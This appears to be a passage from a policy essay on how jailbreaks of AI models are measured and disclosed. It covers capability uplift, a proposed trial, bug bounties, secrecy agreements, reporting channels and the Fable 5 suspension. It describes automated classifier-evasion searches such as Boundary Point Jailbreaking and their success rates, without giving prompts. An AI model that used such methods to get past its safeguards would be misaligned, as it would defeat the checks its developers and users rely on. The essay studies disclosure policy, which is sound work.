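An assessor has to decide which models to compare against. Five of the eight models Anthropic named in its comparison after the Amazon report were Claude models, which Anthropic could restrict. Kimi K2.7 is a better comparison, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. The assessor also has to decide how reliable the alternative must be. If a weaker model finds a flaw once in 50 attempts and the jailbroken one finds it every time, both can find it, but the jailbreak saves the attacker a great deal of time and checking.

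Capability gain is harder to measure when all models improve together. Suppose five companies release models with the same new hacking ability in the same month, and someone jailbreaks each of them. If an assessor counts the other four as existing tools, every jailbreak has a capability gain of zero, even though attackers can now do something that was impossible a month earlier. Each company could correctly say that patching its own model would make little difference, because attackers would keep the ability unless all five patched.

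One remedy would be to count only what an attacker can get without bypassing anyone's safeguards. In the example, none of the five models would then count as an existing tool for the others. Anthropic's statement about the Amazon report came close to this rule when it said that other public models could find the flaws without a bypass. The rule would not help once an open-weight model gained the same ability, but by then it really would be available to everyone.

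The Log4Shell method compares each jailbreak with the tools available today. This is right for deciding whether to rush out a patch, because blocking one source of widely available help achieves little, but it is a poor measure of how dangerous models have become. It would help if assessors also scored each jailbreak against the tools available at a fixed earlier date, such as a year before. They would then notice if attackers were gaining abilities quickly, even while every new jailbreak scored zero against today's tools.

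### Whether attackers would find the same jailbreaks

Even a jailbreak with a high capability gain would add little if attackers were about to find it themselves. The Amazon researchers found theirs within two days of Fable 5's release, and it mainly involved describing the task differently. A programmer whose request Fable 5 had refused might well have found it by accident.

Automated search makes independent discovery more likely for difficult jailbreaks as well. Zhu and colleagues tested Boundary Point Jailbreaking, which uses only a system's responses to search for text that makes a classifier misjudge a request. One run against Anthropic's classifiers produced 135 usable pieces of text. With these, 92% to 100% of 25 harmful biology prompts got past the classifiers, depending on the Claude model, and the models' accuracy fell by less than 5%. The best of the other jailbreaks reached 84%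 on two of the three models and reduced accuracy more, while most of the rest almost never got through.

The researchers also checked whether text that was better at fooling the classifier made the model's answers worse, and found no such trade-off. Developers therefore can't assume that attackers who get past stronger safeguards will get worse answers.

Anthropic ran these attacks on its own system, before Fable 5 launched with stronger classifiers. An outsider would have to make the same attempts through ordinary accounts, where a long series of blocked requests could lead to a ban. Zhu and colleagues describe the likely user of such a search as a well-resourced adversary. Attackers with fewer resources could more easily run simpler searches, such as Franco's.

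The claim that attackers would find a jailbreak anyway can mean that at least one of them would or that most of them would. Suppose 50 groups are searching independently, and each has a 2% chance of success in any week. After ten weeks, the chance that at least one has found a jailbreak is 1 − 0.98^500, or more than 99.9%, but the chance for any particular group is only 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Publishing a jailbreak would give it to all 50 groups at once, including the roughly four in five that would otherwise still be searching.

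How much a public jailbreak adds depends on who the attackers are and how soon the developer patches it. A spy agency that can run its own searches gains a few weeks at most. A small gang or an individual who might never have found a jailbreak alone gains much more. As automated search becomes cheaper, more attackers will be able to run their own searches, and a published prompt will add less. A published search program could then matter more than any single prompt, because its user can run it again after a patch.

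The ease of automated search for jailbreaks also weakens the case that hobbyists provide a service. A developer can run the same programs before release, with full access to the model and no risk of a ban. If the programs find most of the jailbreaks hobbyists would post, those posts add little for attackers or for the developer.

### An experiment on uplift

A randomised trial could measure the uplift from a public jailbreak directly. The organisers would recruit both beginners and security professionals and set them a realistic task that harms nobody, such as breaking into a sealed test network with flaws unknown to the participants. Everyone would have the internet, ordinary security tools, open-weight models and a leading model with its normal safeguards. The organisers would then assign each participant at random to one of four groups:

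| Group | Additional help |
|---|---|
| A | None |
| B | A collection of public jailbreaks |
| C | Software that searches for jailbreaks |
| D | A version of the leading model without refusals |

The uplift from publication would be the difference in success between B and A. If C did as well as B, attackers with search software would have little need for published jailbreaks. D would show how much help the safeguards were blocking. If D did no better than A, even a perfect jailbreak would add nothing to the tools people already had.

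The trial would need a developer's cooperation, at least for the unrestricted model. Nikolić and colleagues asked for research access to such models in 2025 to measure the jailbreak tax on truly harmful tasks. The developer would also have to exempt participants from bans, or record when it would have banned them, since getting caught is part of what limits a real attacker.

The number of participants would depend on how large an effect the organisers wanted to detect. If 20% of group A succeeded and 40% of group B did, about 80 people in each group would give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. Detecting a rise from 20% to 30% would take about 290 in each. Beginners and professionals might gain very different amounts, and measuring the effect separately for each would require that many participants of each kind. The organisers should also record time and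 cost, because a jailbreak that cuts a month's work to a day is valuable to an attacker even if they would eventually have succeeded without it.

A result for hacking would not settle the question for biology. It would also become outdated quickly, because the trial would have to use current models and tools. A new open-weight model could reduce the uplift to zero within months, and a new closed model could increase it just as fast.

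## How rules for disclosing jailbreaks formed

Someone who finds a jailbreak has to decide whom to tell, when, and in how much detail. For faults in ordinary software, the established custom is called coordinated disclosure. The finder tells the maker privately, then publishes once a patch is out or an agreed period has passed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the custom as a compromise that researchers and software companies reached after a long struggle. The companies got time to repair their products, typically a few months, and the researchers kept the right to publish, so no company could keep a fault secret indefinitely.

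Most proposals for jailbreaks start from this custom, but it depends on assumptions that often fail when the fault is in a language model.

### Where the software custom fits badly

Coordinated disclosure is simplest when one company can repair the fault. The Inception jailbreak worked on eight companies' services, and the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) did not warn them all at the same time. When it published its note in April 2025, most of the companies had had 50 days to respond, but Meta had had 38 and X only 17. The note lists Microsoft's Copilot among the affected services but contains no entry for Microsoft's response.

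Ordinary software can have this problem too. In July 2026, *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter from the disclosure project disclose.io, covered a flaw that the security company Wiz had found in six AI coding assistants. Malicious code could trick a user into approving changes to files outside the project. Amazon, Cursor and Google fixed their products, and two other companies were still working on fixes. Anthropic disputed that the behaviour was a vulnerability, although it had added a warning for users before receiving Wiz's report.

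A finder can coordinate with several companies at once, but this gets harder as the number grows. Suppose each of eight companies has an 80% chance of patching a jailbreak within 45 days. If they work independently, the chance that all eight finish in time is 0.8^8, or about 17%. Waiting for the slowest company may take a very long time, but publishing earlier exposes that company's users.

The custom also assumes that everyone can agree on what the fault is. Wiz and Anthropic disagreed about whether the behaviour was a fault, but both could identify the software involved. With jailbreaks, companies usually decide what counts by how harmful the answer is. Anthropic told SecurityWeek that a true jailbreak must give meaningful help with high-risk activities. Under that definition, someone can accurately report that a model answered a forbidden question and still be told that it isn't a jailbreak.

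A company cannot promise that a fix for a jailbreak will last. Anthropic acknowledged in June 2026 that software faults are generally easier to find and patch than jailbreaks. In its statement on the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic wrote that someone would probably find universal jailbreaks eventually, and its aim was to make them very expensive to produce.

Google gives a similar reason for not running a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, saying that repairs require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that developers can now block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng and colleagues' experiments support this claim for the reported technique and its close variants. But Google is right that the underlying weakness may remain, so a finder who waits for the patch before posting the prompt may still be giving readers something they can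 make work again with a few changes.

Finally, a publication deadline does less to help users when the flaw is a jailbreak. When someone publishes a software fault, users can install the update or switch off the faulty component, but chatbot users have nothing to install. Companies that build products on the model could restrict what those products do, but for that they mainly need to know which models are affected and how badly, and rarely need the prompt. A deadline for publishing a general description is therefore easy to defend, and much easier than one for publishing the prompt. A deadline for the description alone would still put pressure on the developer.

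Anthropic's disclosure deadlines depend on whose product is at fault. When it finds faults in other people's software, it aims to publish details of serious ones after 30 days and others after 45, or after a patch comes out. In its *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025), Anthropic asks people who find faults in its own systems to wait for written notice before they publish, but it sets no deadline for giving that notice, so a researcher who follows the policy could wait indefinitely. Anthropic says it fully supports the right to publish and only wants to coordinate the timing.

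### From public posts to private bounties

The first jailbreakers mostly ignored the custom and posted DAN and its successors at once. No company was offering them anything to do otherwise. OpenAI's first bug bounty, in April 2023, paid between $200 and $20,000 for software faults but nothing for jailbreaks. OpenAI explained that problems with a model's behaviour did not fit well in such a programme because they were not individual bugs. That was a fair point about repairs, but excluding jailbreaks left hobbyists with more to gain from posting a good one than from reporting it.

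Academics began to notify companies around the same time. Wei and colleagues sent their results to OpenAI and Anthropic in 2023 and withheld their strongest prompts. Lin and colleagues told Poe and FlowGPT about the malicious chatbots on their sites that autumn, before publishing their study in 2024. Academics lose relatively little by waiting, since their papers take months to appear anyway, but a hobbyist who waits may see someone else post the same trick first.

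Companies then began to pay for a narrow set of jailbreaks. In August 2024, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for new universal jailbreaks in high-risk areas such as chemical and biological weapons. It had already been running an invite-only programme for its released models with HackerOne, a company that manages bug bounties. The August programme gave participants access to safeguards that Anthropic had not yet deployed. Anthropic replaced it in May 2025 with another invite-only programme, and also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks related to biological and similar threats. It said limiting the number of participants let it respond promptly.

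OpenAI kept jailbreaks out of its general programmes and ran separate, private ones for biology. When it launched a bounty for safety problems in 2026, it again put jailbreaks "out of scope", in a statement quoted in Help Net Security's *Make OpenAI's models misbehave and earn a reward*. For example, it won't pay for getting a model to use rude language or reveal information that anyone could easily find with a search engine. It may pay for other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix.

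The first condition is sensible, because many popular jailbreaks give attackers nothing new. The second again relies on the assumption from software that a fault has a definite fix. A serious jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix might not meet this condition, even though the company would have even more reason to want to know about it.

Government testers have a much closer relationship with developers. Xander Davies leads a team at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) that looks for universal jailbreaks. In *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies says the team found and reported several attacks on ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, then worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to fix them. This is close to how coordinated disclosure should work, but it depends on a relationship that very few outsiders have.

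### Safe harbour and a shared reporting system

In 2024 Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a safe harbour in which AI companies would promise not to sue people who test their systems in good faith or ban their accounts. They also argued that coordinated disclosure should cover safety problems as well as security faults, which would extend it to jailbreaks. They then tried out their ideas with hundreds of red-teamers at the hacker convention DEF CON.

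A larger proposal followed in March 2025. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) introduced a standard form for reporting flaws, legal wording that companies could adopt to protect researchers, and designs for bounties. It also recommended a central organisation to sort reports and pass them on. The paper argued that many people who find flaws tell nobody or only one developer, leaving other affected companies unaware.

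The group released a working demonstration, FLARE-AI, on 1 July 2026. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) describes how the software begins with a few questions about the kind of problem and then shows only the relevant parts of the form. Reporters must fill in six fields and can fill in up to 30. The software then suggests which developers, coordinators and databases should receive the report, and the reporter chooses among them. If the problem involves child sexual abuse material, FLARE-AI directs the reporter to the authorities instead of accepting the material.

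This would save a conscientious finder a lot of work. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre estimate that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations can take a day or more. They examined 12 existing reporting systems and found that they required different information, classified harms differently and had different rules about what could be shared.

The demonstration could deliver reports to only a few organisations at launch. Anthropic and Google were among the developers consulted on the design, but that doesn't commit either of them to act on a report. A system that sends every serious jailbreak to many organisations would also need very good security, because each additional recipient increases the chance that a working prompt leaks before anyone has patched it.

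### CERT/CC and paid intermediaries

CERT/CC was an obvious candidate for the central organisation. It has coordinated software disclosures since 1988, and its April 2025 note on Inception and a second jailbreak showed that it would accept jailbreak reports. A hobbyist who contacts CERT/CC doesn't need to find the right person at every company, and the companies know that a public note is likely to follow.

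CERT/CC can't make a company respond, and its note on Inception included a statement only from DeepSeek. But a public note still records when the companies were warned, and outsiders can check that record later.

People can also disclose jailbreaks through commercial intermediaries such as 0DIN, which collects them through a bug bounty and uses them to build a scanner that tests other models. In June 2026, 0DIN tried known jailbreaks on three of Anthropic's models. It found 130 that worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and at least 11 on Fable 5, which was suspended before 0DIN finished testing it.

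These results are an encouraging sign of Anthropic's progress, but they also show that some known jailbreaks still work on the next model. They are a poor measure of danger, because a jailbreak that produces rude jokes counts the same as one that produces malware. 0DIN also has a commercial interest in showing that companies need to keep scanning for old jailbreaks.

An intermediary can take a long time to publish. In August 2026, 0DIN (2026) published a notice about a low-severity jailbreak affecting three Claude models, which it recorded as disclosed on 19 August 2025. The gap was 357 days, compared with 50 for the CERT/CC note. Such a long delay gives a developer plenty of time to respond, but the public learns about the weakness after the company has moved on to newer models, when the information is of little use for choosing between products.

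### New terms after the Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic opened a more public channel after the government suspended Fable 5 over a reported jailbreak. On 30 June 2026, it announced a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks in the model. It also promised that a team would monitor its "key jailbreak submission channels" around the clock, and that it would start deploying preliminary safeguards as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe kind. Anthropic committed to more than most companies do, but it did not say how quickly it would reply to people who report jailbreaks or patch less severe ones.

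Anyone can submit to the programme without signing a non-disclosure agreement, according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave. Finders can publish after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and they can report the same jailbreak to other companies. The programme pays nothing. Anthropic also says it doesn't regard techniques for revealing Claude's system prompt as a security risk, so the programme excludes them, although they are popular with jailbreakers.

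Its programme for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons is far more restrictive, as is OpenAI's programme for biology. OpenAI has limited the biology programme to GPT-5.6 and later models since its GPT-5.5 challenge ended on 27 July.

| Programme | Who can take part | Payment | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 | Anyone | None | Allowed once the timing is coordinated |
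| Anthropic, CBRN jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | Bounty | Only with Anthropic's consent, even after a fix |
| OpenAI, biology jailbreaks | Accepted applicants | $50,000 for a universal jailbreak | Restricted by an NDA |

Barton-Cooper and Gleave think outside pressure explains the difference between Anthropic's two programmes better than the size of the risks does. The open programme appeared as the government lifted its controls, which supports their view. Another plausible reason is that security professionals have a culture of publishing software faults, and they can often demonstrate a hacking jailbreak using faults that defenders already know about. A convincing demonstration of a biological-weapons jailbreak, however, may contain instructions that nobody should publish.

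Other companies offer less. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) exclude jailbreaks from any disclosure programmes they have. Google relies on reporting tools inside its products. Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried them and found a "thumbs-down" button with a choice of labels, and a form for reporting illegal content. Neither let them describe the method behind a jailbreak or guaranteed a reply. A button is a poor way to report a technique that works on thousands of requests, though it may be enough for an ordinary user who sees one bad answer.

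### Secrecy and control of the data

Secrecy agreements are the most contentious part of the bounties. OpenAI's agreement for the GPT-5.5 challenge covered "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that neither company's terms make clear whether a participant may tell another company about a jailbreak that also works on that company's models. If this is forbidden, a participant could be paid for finding a dangerous weakness but barred from warning other companies whose users are exposed to it.

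Katie Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bug bounty, asks why anyone would sign an NDA to tell a company what is wrong with it. Some hobbyists agree. Comments on the forum Hacker News about OpenAI's GPT-5.5 challenge were mostly critical, and one person who was interested in the work wrote that signing was "a lot to ask". These comments suggest that secrecy deters some applicants, but they are too few to show how many capable people stayed away.

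The companies have good reasons for some secrecy. A working jailbreak for weapons information is dangerous until the company patches it, and even a general description may help someone reconstruct it. Participants may also see unreleased safeguards. These reasons weaken after a patch, when a short public account of what failed and how long the fix took would usually add little risk.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose keeping the full prompts and harmful answers secret, while letting people who find jailbreaks describe their work in general terms once the flaw is patched or a fixed period has passed. Finders could also tell governments and other affected companies. This seems a reasonable compromise, but companies would still judge which general descriptions are safe. The proposal therefore works best with the independent organisation they also want, which would grade reports, notify everyone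 affected and publish statistics. Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers, so he knows the problem well but also works in a field that would gain from more outside testing.

Pay is a related complaint. Anthropic has itself argued that without legitimate, well-paid channels, a malicious finder may prefer to sell a jailbreak on the black market. Its restricted programme pays finders but gives them little freedom to publish. They can publish under its open programme for Fable 5, but that work is unpaid, so someone who needs the income and also wants public credit has to give up one of them.

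People also disagree about what companies may do with the jailbreaks they receive. In its general HackerOne bounty for software faults, Anthropic requires finders to give it full rights to use the data in their reports, including sharing details with third parties when necessary. This helps it repair faults in other people's components. For jailbreaks, a similar right would let a company train classifiers on a report and share it with competitors whose models have the same weakness.

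Safety would probably improve if companies shared more information about jailbreaks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have already agreed to exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, but outsiders don't know how much they do so. The hobbyists' objection is about who else benefits from their work. Pliny wanted Anthropic to release the data from its 2025 challenge to everyone, and 0DIN shows that a collection of jailbreaks can become a commercial product. A company could partly address this objection by crediting finders, paying them when it reuses their work, and giving vetted researchers access to prompts that no longer work.

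### Bans and legal protection

Anthropic promises, in the terms of its HackerOne bounty for software faults, not to take legal action against people who follow its rules in good faith, and reserves the right to decide who has done so. The promise doesn't mention account bans. Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks from the programme and asks people to email them to a separate address, so it is unclear whether the promise covers people who report them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that testing for harmful answers usually breaks a company's usage policy, which gives the company grounds for a ban even if it never considers suing.

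Developers can't exempt everyone who claims to be a researcher, because criminals make the same claim. Anthropic requires participants in its bounty for software faults to register test accounts with their HackerOne email address and to attach their username to each request their software sends. A developer could partly solve the problem by requiring the same of jailbreak testers and having a person review an account before banning it. Criminals might register too, so the developer would still need to monitor these accounts and limit what they could obtain. Pliny and others who work under pseudonyms might refuse to register if they had to give their real names.

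A company's promise also doesn't determine what the law allows. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, liability depends on whether someone had authorisation to access a computer. *Policy Pulse* describes an appeal in which Amazon and the AI company Perplexity disagree about whether an AI agent can use a customer's own login after Amazon has forbidden it. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argues that an agent acting for the customer should count as authorised, but considers the outcome unsettled. The case isn't about jailbreaks, but it could affect people who use their own accounts in ways that an AI company forbids.

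Testers in Britain have been asking for a legal defence under the Computer Misuse Act. As of July 2026, no date had been set for the reform. Its advocates described the defence under discussion as very narrow, with no protection for bug-bounty hunting or for writing code to demonstrate an attack. The separate cybersecurity bill then going through Parliament would not help testers.

New American rules mostly place duties on developers instead of protecting the people who report to them. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require large developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and undergo independent safety audits every year. It takes effect in 2028. A June 2026 executive order directed the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities found with AI. HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, Ilona Cohen, warned that it might hold meetings and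 collect information but stall on repairs. HackerOne sells disclosure services, so it has an interest in how the clearinghouse works, but repairs already stall after people report jailbreaks.

### Reports that go unanswered

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, at the company's address for safety problems. The report contained screenshots of harmful answers, including redacted evidence of step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that xAI sent only an automatic reply.

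A company that doesn't reply to a jailbreak report may still fix the problem. Barton-Cooper found that newer Grok models were much more resistant to the same jailbreak. The company may have used the report without acknowledging it, or strengthened its safeguards for other reasons. But a finder who hears nothing can't tell whether publication would be safe, and may reasonably conclude that the company needs public pressure.

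Anthropic faces similar complaints. Kuszmar says it did not answer his reports about Inception. *Cross-Model Context Inheritance in Anthropic's Claude* describes a 94-day wait for a substantive reply about a different supposed flaw. According to this account, Anthropic sent two template messages on the same day in February 2026, and nobody replied from its address for model bugs, where it directs people to report jailbreaks. The account is unverified and comes from someone with a grievance. Anthropic may have concluded that there was no flaw, but it could have briefly told the reporter so.

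Gleave's experience suggests that access to the right people is not always enough to get a problem fixed. He has contacts at many developers, and they listen to him. But the developers dispute how severe his findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards, and don't guarantee that they will act.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits contributes to the silence, since a written record of a known danger could later help someone prove negligence. Legal scholars raised this concern in 2024. The incentive is plausible, but there is no direct evidence that it caused any of these failures. Ignoring a report would also be a poor legal strategy, because the finder keeps a dated copy.

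A simpler explanation is that companies receive too many bad reports. Anthropic requires a working demonstration in its software bounty and says it may close AI-written reports that are false or merely theoretical. Jailbreak reports are probably harder to sort than software reports, because a model may answer differently each time and a specialist has to judge whether the answer is dangerous. Companies could reduce the burden by asking for the exact prompt, the model's name, and the number of attempts and successes. In return, they could give the finder a reference number and a deadline for a decision.

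### The technique that Pliny withheld

On 24 July 2026, Pliny said they had a technique that worked on every leading model but would not release it because doing so might lead to more model bans. The decision was surprising because Pliny had built a reputation on posting jailbreaks within hours of a model's release and had argued for publishing the exact wording.

Nobody can check a technique that its author keeps private, so the announcement is weak evidence that it works on every model. The claim is plausible because earlier jailbreaks have worked on many companies' models. But according to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, research by one of the two authors found tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks in two of the four leading models it examined but none in the other two, so a single technique that worked on every leading model would be unusual.

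Pliny had good reason to worry about bans. The government's controls had made Fable 5 unavailable to everyone for more than two weeks in June. 0DIN blamed the suspension mainly on Pliny's viral post, although most accounts give Amazon's report a much larger role. OpenAI had also limited GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners at the government's request, from 26 June until its public release on 9 July.

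The later launch of GPT-5.6 is evidence that a serious jailbreak doesn't always lead to a ban. OpenAI disclosed on launch day that AISI had found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks, often within hours, and that some let the model carry out long tasks such as developing attacks on software. *Policy Pulse* considered this arguably worse than what Amazon had found in Fable 5, but OpenAI still released the model publicly. An important difference between the cases is that AISI had privileged access before release and reported to the developer. A jailbreak that was posted anonymously and worked for anyone might get a harsher reaction.

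Withholding the technique kept it from criminals who could not find it themselves. It also kept it from the developers, unless Pliny told them privately, and the announcement may have encouraged other people to look for it. Coordinated disclosure is meant to avoid this choice between telling everyone and telling nobody. To report a technique that affects every leading model, though, Pliny would have needed to use Anthropic's open programme for the hacking uses, apply to the restricted programmes for the biological ones, and rely on an email address or a feedback button for some other companies.

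A private report might not have removed the risk of a ban either. In June, Anthropic promised to notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks. The promise is sensible because officials may need to warn potential victims, but it means a confidential report can reach the same people who suspended Fable 5. Hobbyists who care mainly about keeping access to powerful models therefore have a reason not to disclose jailbreaks at all, even privately.

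Developers often replace their models, so the technique may have stopped working without anyone patching it. Someone would have to run it again to find out whether it still works.

People who find jailbreaks could make better decisions if they knew what would cause the government to restrict a model. Anthropic's draft severity scale might help if officials agreed to use it. The June executive order instead called for a classified process, due by 1 August, to decide which models are capable enough at hacking to need government scrutiny. Because the threshold is classified, hobbyists can't consult it when deciding whether to report a jailbreak.
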